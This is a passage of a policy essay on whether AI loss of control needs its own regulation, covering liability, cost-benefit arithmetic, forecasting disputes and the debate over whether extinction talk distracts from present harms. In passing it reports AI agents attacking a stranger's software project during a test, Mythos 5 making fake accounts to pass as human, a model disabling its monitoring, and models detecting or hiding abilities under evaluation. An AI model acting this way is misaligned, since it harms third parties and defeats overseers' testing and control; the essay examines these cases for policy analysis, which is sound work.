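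Koçak and colleagues describe an earlier project in which small groups of experts from opposing sides barely changed their views, even after months of structured discussion. That project also traced the dispute to differing forecasts and causal models.

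## Does loss of control need a risk category of its own?

Governments usually learn how to regulate a dangerous product from the harm it does. Cars killed people for decades before most countries made seat belts compulsory. Meanwhile, victims sued, insurers charged bad drivers more, and the police arrested drunk drivers. People who want separate rules for loss of control argue that none of this would work against an AI system that had permanently escaped human control, so governments would have to act before the first disaster, on incomplete evidence.

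A separate category would mean duties aimed specifically at loss of control. For example, a developer might have to test whether its model evades oversight, even if the model had harmed nobody and the developer had broken no other rule.

### Where ordinary law falls short

The most important part of the argument is that loss of control could be irreversible. If a rule on AI turned out to be too strict, a legislature could relax it, and people would get most of the benefits late. The delay would still do real harm, especially to anyone who died waiting for a medicine. But if the rule were too lax and people permanently lost control, nobody could tighten it afterwards. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to become safe, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control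 in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

People may still be able to learn something in advance. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first, and the incidents of 2026 have already led AISI to tighten its monitoring. But people can learn only from failures they hear about. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that American state laws may be poorly suited to incidents like OpenAI's at Hugging Face, and that the European duty to report them also has important limits. To show the danger of underreporting, it also cites a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. If the last failure in a series would be permanent, the earlier ones are unusually valuable evidence, and a law that makes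 companies disclose them is worth having.

Liability also fails for disasters well short of extinction, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers underinvest in safety because they face pressure to outpace competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn $10 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, and the release looks very profitable.

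Compulsory insurance would help with accidents that an insurer could survive. Insurers can pay for a few house fires because they collect premiums on thousands of houses that don't burn. They cannot do this if one event destroys every house at once, and they struggle to set a premium without data on past losses. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or file a claim. Liability and insurance can still make developers more careful about small accidents, and some of that care would presumably reduce the larger danger too, but the incentive is far too weak for the worst case.

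Deciding who is criminally liable for what an AI system does is hard, though less so than people sometimes suppose. In 2023 Michael Frank, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, considered an algorithm that hacks into a computer. In CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, he thought it reasonable to assume that its developer, the person instructing it, or both would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he was content to let the courts decide which. But that law is mainly about people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers, and the staff who set AISI's puzzle in July did not intend their agents to attack a stranger's software project. A legislature could close this gap by punishing recklessness, as it does with drivers, but that would deter only the people around the system,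 since nobody knows how to deter the system itself with a prison sentence.

The harm would also cross borders. An escaped system could run on servers in any country, so a state that regulated its own developers perfectly would still depend on how well other states regulated theirs. Each state would bear the full burden of its own regulation but share the benefit with every other state, which gives it a reason to regulate too little.

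### Is it different from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change?

Most of these features are familiar from other dangers.

| Feature | Loss of control | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could be permanent for humanity | Yes, in its strict form | Possibly | Possibly | Less likely, though some damage lasts for centuries |
| Too large to compensate or insure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely |
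| No person intends the harm | Usually | Only if it starts by mistake | Only if it starts with an accident | Yes |
| Crosses borders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cause makes plans that nobody directs | Yes | No | No | No |

Only loss of control involves an adversary that makes plans and that no person commands. A nuclear enemy also makes plans, but its leaders fear retaliation and can sign a treaty. A virus can mutate to evade a vaccine without knowing that the vaccine exists, whereas a misaligned AI might read about the measures against it and prepare for them. Irreversibility and the failure of insurance do not set loss of control apart, because both would also apply to a war or a pandemic that killed everyone. Climate change also has no single culprit, since billions of people contribute to it without wishing anybody harm.

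This affects what the rules should contain. The features that loss of control shares with other dangers are reasons for precaution. If the only problem were a very large loss, lawmakers could extend to AI the approach governments already take to nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens, without a new category. An adversary that can plan calls for more specific duties, such as testing models for deception before anyone uses them. Those duties would do little to stop humans from gradually losing power, which may happen without any adversary.

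Some people deny that AI belongs among these risks. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* groups it with the population bomb and peak oil as imaginary catastrophes, and argues that only global nuclear war posed a real existential risk. The list is a useful reminder that frightening forecasts tend to get more attention than they deserve. But it is limited as evidence about extinction, because anyone alive to compile it would see a long record of survival whether the past risks were small or large. It is better evidence that many forecasters were too confident, though it doesn't show whether the people worried about AI are making the same mistake.

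### What would a small reduction in the risk be worth?

American agencies often use the value of a statistical life, currently about $13 million, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Economists estimate this value from how much money people will give up for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. If each of a million people would pay $13 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death.

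The same method gives a rough value for a rule that makes extinction less likely. The benefit is the number of people, times the value of a statistical life, times the reduction in the probability of extinction. For about 340 million Americans, the first two figures multiply to roughly $4.4 quadrillion.

| Reduction in the probability of extinction | Value to all Americans | Value per person |
|---|---|---|
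| 1 in 1,000 | $4.4 trillion | $13,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $4.4 billion | $13 |

Suppose a rule would cost the economy $50 billion. If only the probability changes, the rule is worth almost 90 times its cost with the first probability and one-eleventh of its cost with the second.

Economists could dispute the other inputs. The result may be much too low, because the calculation leaves out people outside the United States and people not yet born. It may instead be too high, because many families could not pay $13,000 for each member. But valuing a life at $10 million or $16 million would change the result by less than a quarter, while people who have thought hard about AI disagree about the probability by factors of hundreds or more.

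Small programmes pass the test easily. Frank points out that NASA has spent about $150 million a year on finding and tracking large asteroids. At the values above, a year of similar spending on AI would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by as little as 1 in 29 million. A rule that holds back a whole industry is much harder to justify.

The calculation also has to use the amount by which the rule reduces the risk, not the risk itself. If the risk is 1 per cent and a rule removes a tenth of it, the reduction is 1 in 1,000. If the rule doesn't work, the reduction is zero however high the risk is, and if the rule backfires, the same arithmetic gives a harm instead of a benefit. People who quote a high probability of doom in support of a particular law therefore also need to show how much the law would reduce it.

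### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think no government should base policy on such calculations. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

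One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events. Car insurers do this. Their estimates might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers they count, which is accurate enough for their business. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction by AI by comparing it to animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, but neither comparison shows how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

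That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about existential risks. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the forecasters' was 0.38 per cent. Estimates varied even more within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said at least 12 per cent, while the lowest quarter of the forecasters gave figures hard to distinguish from zero on the organisers' graph. Most participants had no quantitative model, and their written reasons resembled speculation that anyone might offer.

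A good forecasting record is not enough reason for governments to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor show why with a thought experiment. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another is identical except that she never gives a figure below 1 per cent, so she exaggerates every danger less likely than that, some of them enormously. Yet with a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure of telling them apart. A good record on elections is therefore almost no evidence that someone can distinguish a 1 per cent risk of extinction from a one-in-a-million risk, and the example above depends entirely on that distinction.

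They also object on political grounds. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids a company to release a model owes the public an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate of a 10 per cent risk does not provide one.

This is a strong case against treating the estimates as measurements, but it does not show that the risk is low, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it does. They do suspect that the estimates are inflated, because people drawn to AI research tend to believe that AI will change the world, and people with high estimates may be more inclined to take up this kind of forecasting. Their political principle also applies to AI companies, since a company that builds a superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk, including many reasonable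 people who reject the company's belief that it is safe.

Some decisions would be the same under either group's estimate of the risk. A rule that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $13 trillion to Americans at the AI experts' median estimate and $1.7 trillion at the forecasters' median. If the rule cost $50 billion, its benefits would far exceed its cost in both cases. Someone who rejects it as too expensive has to believe that the true risk is far below both medians, or that the rule would hardly reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even the forecasters may have vastly overestimated the risk, and that restricting AI development would probably make it worse. But the claim about restrictions is also a forecast about an unprecedented technology, so it needs the kind of justification that they ask of everyone else.

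They propose that governments choose measures that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". This is a sensible test for a first set of rules, because people can support such measures without agreeing on how likely the risk is. But it would be too strict for every rule, and few people would apply it to an army or a flood defence. It excludes any measure that pays off only if the risk is substantial, even when the risk is substantial.

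### How low should the bar be?

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) applies a principle from ordinary risk management, that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Doctors in an emergency room treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. Price concludes that anyone setting aside concerns about existential risk bears an extremely high burden of proof, and criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing them in a 2023 editorial without the expertise to do so.

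Price suggests the risk of flying as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI that threatens the species. Airlines run about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or around one per 10 million flights. This limit is hard to apply because nobody has said what would count as one flight for AI. It could be a new model, a year of development or the whole history of AI, and the choice makes an enormous difference. Still, Price needs only the weaker point that a danger to eight billion people deserves attention at probabilities that would not matter much for a danger to seven people.

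Seven astronauts died on the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in its boosters might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price uses the case to answer the objection that the probabilities for AI lack a statistical basis. There were no large trials to settle the risk for *Challenger* either, and the estimates differed a thousandfold, but this hardly excused the decision to launch. He accepts that the engineers' expertise was much clearer, since they had designed the part they were worried about. Another difference that favours the sceptics is that NASA could have waited for a warmer day, whereas a long delay to AI could be very expensive.

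The other standard objection is Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a reward so large that even a tiny chance he is honest makes this a good bet. If huge outcomes count even at tiny probabilities, it seems that anyone with a grand enough story can make you do anything. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger in arguments about AI, especially from people who count all the future lives that extinction would prevent. The loss can then seem practically infinite, which would make reducing AI risk more important than every other purpose of government.

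Price replies that this is a reasonable worry about some arguments, but that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". This reply is weak on its own, because the sceptics' complaint is that those claims have no foundation. But there is evidence for the risk from AI, unlike for the mugger's claim. Researchers have watched AI agents deceive people and attack strangers' computers. And the cost-benefit example above counts only the deaths of living Americans, at the value their government uses for road safety. It includes no infinities and no future generations, and $4.4 billion for a one-in-a-million reduction is a large but ordinary sum for a government.

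Price puts the burden of proof on those who would ignore the danger, because missing a real one could be fatal, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who would restrict freedom, because a state needs to justify its use of force. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because taking a risk seriously is less drastic than stopping an industry. A low standard of evidence is appropriate for research, monitoring and the duty to report incidents. It is reasonable to ask for much more evidence before taking away people's livelihoods or giving officials control over what scientists may publish, though not for proof, which would arrive too late.

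### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have a second argument, which would hold even with better probability estimates. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will resemble electricity or the internet more than a new species. They think it may transform society, but slowly, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools and will keep people in charge of important decisions. They expect most of the harm to come from people who use AI for their own ends, through job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power.

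Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the dangers they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it depends on events that have yet to happen, and more observation will not remove much of the uncertainty. The prospect of settling the question is a good reason to fund research on misalignment, but a weaker reason to wait for the results before acting, because governments should prepare for an asteroid with a 2 per cent chance of impact.

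They argue that the risk might be zero because an AI would have to prove itself in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ran red lights or robbed the shop, its owner would switch it off and the maker would redesign it. A system that hid its faults until it was powerful would be harder to catch, but they treat deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model, use other AI systems to detect deception, and place further defences outside the model.

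The incidents of 2026 only partly support this argument. Mythos 5 misbehaved in a test, and AISI stopped it within about an hour of noticing, much as the argument predicts. But the test reached a real person's software project, and the model had been in use since June, so it had already passed any earlier checks. Cal Newport comes close to the normal-technology view in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face is a good example of what to fear in the near future, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and entirely avoidable.

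*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes several of the underlying claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress faces strict speed limits, and that people can control a system well enough without aligning it. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is some evidence against strict speed limits, but it isn't evidence that hospitals and ministries will adopt the models any faster. Slow adoption protects much better against job losses than against loss of control, because a system could escape from a laboratory before any hospital had adopted it.

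### Resilience instead of restriction

However AI develops, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They defended this approach in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity because of harm that hasn't happened, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They argue that more extraordinary interventions need stronger justification.

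Their main example is nuclear non-proliferation, which took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They see no such bottleneck for AI. The basic techniques are widely known, and freely available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. If restrictions delay the spread of AI by only a few months, governments should use that time to strengthen their defences, because a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo the restrictions all at once.

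Narayanan and Kapoor see a hopeful precedent in cybersecurity. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws and learning to repair software faster, not by restricting access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws far better than any unaided human have been free to download for years, and defenders have benefited from them at least as much as attackers. For biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

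Most of these examples concern misuse, and the argument is weaker for loss of control. If a terrorist misuses a model, restricting the developer does burden someone who isn't directly responsible. But the developer is the person most directly responsible when a misaligned model escapes. A duty to contain one's own system is also less extraordinary than it sounds, since zoos have a similar duty to contain their animals.

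Resilience has a limit too. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on the slow loss of human influence, wrote in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". The author wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. The remark is true of recovery, which requires survivors, but resilience also includes measures that stop a shock from growing into a disaster. A well-maintained power grid is harder for an escaped AI agent to break into, as it is for a human hacker. No one can yet say how much this would help against an adversary much more capable than the people maintaining the grid.

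### Positions in the middle

Several measures would help under either view of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor list early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, reporting of harmful incidents, openness from developers, research on risks and more technical expertise in government. Someone convinced that superintelligence is near could support all of these and still think that far more is needed.

The agreement does not extend to measures that reduce one danger but worsen another. Releasing powerful models openly spreads defensive tools and prevents a few companies from controlling them, which is valuable if AI is a normal technology. But if a model could escape human control, no one could recall it after an open release. Licences that let only a few developers build advanced AI make a superintelligence easier to monitor but concentrate power. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that compromise will not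 resolve this conflict. For now, they would cautiously promote open models and competition, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently from how they expect.

*Radical Optionality* makes a related argument that governments should build the institutions to oversee AI now, so that they can choose later among a broad range of responses. It assumes there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and that how it would do so is deeply uncertain. Koonin reaches a similar recommendation from a more pessimistic starting point in a working paper for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. He thinks it would be harder to check compliance with limits on AI than with limits on earlier technologies that have both civilian and military uses. He wants governments to shape AI's development,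 strengthen resilience, and make sure that whoever leads the field does so with some transparency.

Scholars at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have also differed in emphasis. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* said policymakers were right to turn away from existential risk for now, because resources were limited and other risks were more urgent, but called it crucial that they understand the threat as AI approaches general intelligence. By September 2026, Brookings was holding a symposium, *Is the AI existential threat real*, on that threat and which regulations could prevent it. That month, Tom Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* called for ways to make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. That view doesn't require any opinion on extinction, because a company that grades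 its own safety tests has a conflict of interest whether the possible harms are small or large.

The rules could also depend on what a model can do. A law could require every developer of a frontier model to test whether the model can copy itself to outside servers or evade monitoring. If the model could do neither, the developer would only have to report the results. If it could do both, the developer would need secure containment and an outside audit before using it, even internally. Legislators who disagree about the probability of extinction could vote for the same law, since those who think the danger is imaginary would expect the expensive duties never to apply.

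Such a law needs a measurable trigger so that officials can tell which systems it covers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) called for strong oversight and transparent reporting requirements for the most advanced AI systems. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a measure known as training compute. Training compute is easy to count before a model exists, but it only roughly predicts the model's abilities, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability. Capability tests measure dangerous abilities more directly, but the newest models often detect that they are being tested. A model that could evade monitoring might therefore not display that ability when tested, and the stricter duties would not apply to the system that most needed them.

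## Does talk of extinction distract from the harms AI already does?

A law that applied only to models able to copy themselves or evade monitoring would not have protected Robert Williams. Facial recognition software wrongly matched him to surveillance camera images, and he was arrested and spent 30 hours in a Detroit jail, according to Masters of Scale's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*. Nobody had lost control of the software, but the police trusted it too much. Williams's case was the first known of its kind, and others followed.

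Critics of existential-risk talk think cases like this get too little attention partly because extinction gets so much. This distraction argument holds that attention to existential risk reduces the attention and resources that go to present harms. It spread in June 2023, within weeks of the Statement on AI Risk, when an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," it concluded. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes this passage to dispute it. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial argued that stories about all-powerful machines encourage countries to race to build them, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also argued that these stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

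Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender put the case more bluntly in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their list of present harms includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They blame the neglect of these harms partly on bad science. They say companies publish research that nobody else can reproduce, people who fear extinction cite it, and regulators end up studying "imaginary scenarios". Their comparison of language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions, has aged badly, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but the harms they list don't depend on how capable the models are.

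Timnit Gebru, Bender and two co-authors had already objected to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in March 2023, after it cited their work. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* (2023) said that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. Their complaint is partly about blame. Talk of what "the AI decided" can obscure the choices of those who designed, bought and used it, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) also warns. In Williams's case, police officers decided to arrest him after a computer suggested a match.

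Joy Buolamwini worries about where money and legislators' time go. Her research found that some facial analysis software misclassified Black women 35 per cent of the time and white men 1 per cent, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *A Call for Centering Focus on People Harmed By AI*. In May 2019 she told Congress about tenants in Brooklyn who were resisting their landlord's plan to install facial recognition, and six months later the landlord dropped the plan. If attention can end a harm that quickly, losing it may let other harms continue. Many present harms are also easy to miss. Automated systems can affect who gets a mortgage or a job interview, as The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023) points out, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved.

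AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, makes a more philosophical version of the argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say the organisation takes long-term risks seriously. They object to a way of reasoning common among longtermists, who think effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. Counting every possible future life can make extinction outweigh everything else, as Narayanan and Kapoor also complain. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that this method is designed to override present concerns, so the two sides cannot have a real discussion while it dominates. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to estimates that count only people now alive.

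Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction also assume part of what they need to prove. They have to show both that it draws attention away from present harms and that the attention goes to something less deserving. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) think one of the root differences between the two camps is how likely they consider uncontrollable AI. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will regard any attention to it as a waste, while someone who thinks it is several per cent may consider some diversion worthwhile. Evidence about attention cannot settle that dispute, but it can show whether attention has moved away from present harms.

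### How is the distraction supposed to happen?

Swoboda and colleagues split the argument into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk, plus the premise that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so readers have some reason to check the paper's reasoning carefully.

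| Premise | Verdict of Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment | Investment rose, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| It lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation | Executives are prominent, but probably because they were already rich and powerful |
| It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence that companies do this consistently |
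| It makes political leaders concentrate on future AI | Recent laws and vetoes suggest otherwise |
| These effects would distract from present harms | Not necessarily, though some distraction is possible |

Their answer on investment is convincing. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT had just shown investors a product that people wanted, and they would presumably have invested more even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The answer on executives is plausible too, since tobacco and energy companies had great influence on policy while playing down the dangers of their products. But talk of extinction could still give AI executives additional influence.

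The evidence on how companies frame AI's risks is thinner. When Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, Google's chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and the company withdrew the feature for further testing. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues infer that OpenAI preferred to restrict discussion of every kind of harm. But these cases don't refute the critics, because a company could conceal a particular fault and still talk freely about dangers decades away.

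The paper's argument about political leaders relies heavily on California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. His decisions show that concern about catastrophe didn't stop California from passing laws on present harms. They are weaker evidence about whether it drew attention away from those harms, because legislators, lobbyists and journalists had spent months arguing over SB 1047 before he vetoed it.

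The last premise is the hardest to judge. Price and Connelly find it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once, and they argue that the two can be connected. For example, if algorithms that keep people hooked on their phones contribute to a mental health crisis, society will be worse at dealing with every other threat. The Noema essay counters that institutions have limited attention as well as limited money, and that people take cues from each other about what to attend to. Its main concern was neglect of climate change, pandemics and nuclear war, but the same could apply to biased software. Both effects are real. A scandal about one food additive can make people forget about another, or it can make them read every label. Only evidence can show which effect is larger for AI.

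### What do alarming headlines do to readers?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim on 10,800 members of the public in 2024. They involved 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

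Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and present harms. In the second, they rated how likely these harms were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The third study used all three measures. If headlines about extinction distract readers from present harms, the people who saw them should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

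| Effect of the existential-risk headlines | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

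The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first study, they also made people think it was slightly more capable of causing present harms, perhaps because bad news about a technology makes people more suspicious of it in general. Participants in the third study considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

Only the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms looks like distraction. After correction for the number of hypotheses, its P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi's third study, which was larger and designed partly to check the earlier results, found a slight rise instead. Its figures imply that the true effect among its participants was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely.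 But it had no British participants, so it can't rule out a difference between the two countries.

These ratings did not make anyone choose between dangers. A person can rate two dangers eight out of ten each, but a committee that spends its only free afternoon on deception by frontier models cannot also spend it on wrongful arrests. Newsrooms and foundations face similar choices. Freire and colleagues accept that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but point out that this leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and the attention of regulators. The experiments also showed people five headlines on a single occasion, while the critics complain about years of coverage.

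### Have lawmakers and funders looked away?

Existential risk suddenly became front-page news in the spring of 2023, which provides a rough test of how talk of extinction affects institutions. If it displaced all other concerns, institutions should have given less attention to present harms soon afterwards.

American lawmakers continued to address AI's present harms in 2023 amid talk of extinction. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on liability for AI-generated content, privacy, workers' rights, the labelling of AI content, elections, deepfakes, and transparency. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models, and Buolamwini welcomed it as comprehensive. Counting bills is a crude measure, since many never pass, and it can't show whether Congress would have passed more of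 them if its members had heard less about extinction.

International meetings fit the critics' account better. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the agendas of Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. It sorts the risks and harms in 167 papers into 14 categories, including discrimination, misinformation and unreliable performance. The review shows that the governments had many risks and harms besides extinction to discuss. However, it doesn't analyse their agendas as systematically as it does the papers, or test why they chose those agendas, and many of the papers had not been peer reviewed.

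The summit's programme does show an imbalance. Three of its four roundtables on risks in November 2023 dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing international processes and national governments could best deal with bias and misinformation. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope for a similar reason. This division of labour is sensible if somebody actually deals with the harms left out. It is also hard to say what the summit displaced, because it might not have happened without the alarm about frontier models.

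Money is another possible sign of distraction. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. That sum is far larger than the budgets of most groups that work on present harms. But those groups were not losing money. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. The foundation also raised its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on efforts against present harms.

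Critics could reply that these groups would have received even more if donors had not been thinking about extinction. They may be right, but an imbalance between two causes doesn't show that one took money from the other. If Open Philanthropy had not funded work on extinction risk from AI, it seems at least as likely, given its interests, to have funded pandemic preparedness or global health as work on biased algorithms.

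Data on public interest support the same conclusion, though less reliably. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after existential risk became news, and several prominent critics of the industry, including Bender and Arvind Narayanan, gained Twitter followers faster than before. In a simple statistical model of the searches, interest in existential risk had little effect on most other topics. It seemed to reduce interest in copyright moderately and to increase interest in the Algorithmic Justice League by about as much. The model also showed a slight reduction in searches for Paul Christiano, who is known for his work on existential risk, so the small effects are probably noise.

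Environmental policy offers a longer record. Air pollution, which contributes to about one death in ten worldwide, competes for attention with climate change, a more distant and speculative danger. Air pollution's share of deaths has nevertheless fallen over the past three decades, though not in the poorest countries. The comparison is only suggestive, because that share might have fallen faster if nobody had worried about the climate. Many of the other indicators stop at the end of 2023, which is early to detect an effect that could take years to reach budgets and laws.

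### Can one rule serve both aims?

Competition for attention matters less if the same rule reduces both present harms and the risk of extinction. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The Noema essay, though sceptical of extinction risk, also argues that work on present concerns would counter longer-term risks.

The pause letter and its angriest critics agreed on some recommendations. Gebru and her co-authors supported the letter's call for watermarks and other ways to tell real media from synthetic, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Such measures could help someone whose face appears in a fake video, and might also make it harder for an AI agent to pass as a human, as Mythos 5 tried to do with its fake accounts.

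Whistleblower protection works similarly. A law cancelling the kind of agreements that OpenAI's employees complained about would help an engineer who found that a model discriminated against disabled applicants as much as one who saw a model disable its own monitoring. Bristow and colleagues give another example of cooperation between the camps, an open letter asking for legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. These researchers need access to models whether they are looking for racism or deception.

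The details of a rule can easily undo this overlap. For example, a duty to report any serious failure would cover both a wrongful arrest and an escaped agent. But if legislators required reports only for incidents that killed dozens of people, the duty would no longer cover the arrest. If they applied it only to models trained with enormous amounts of computing power, it would exclude most facial recognition software. A ban on police use of facial recognition, by contrast, would prevent more cases like Williams's but do nothing about loss of control.

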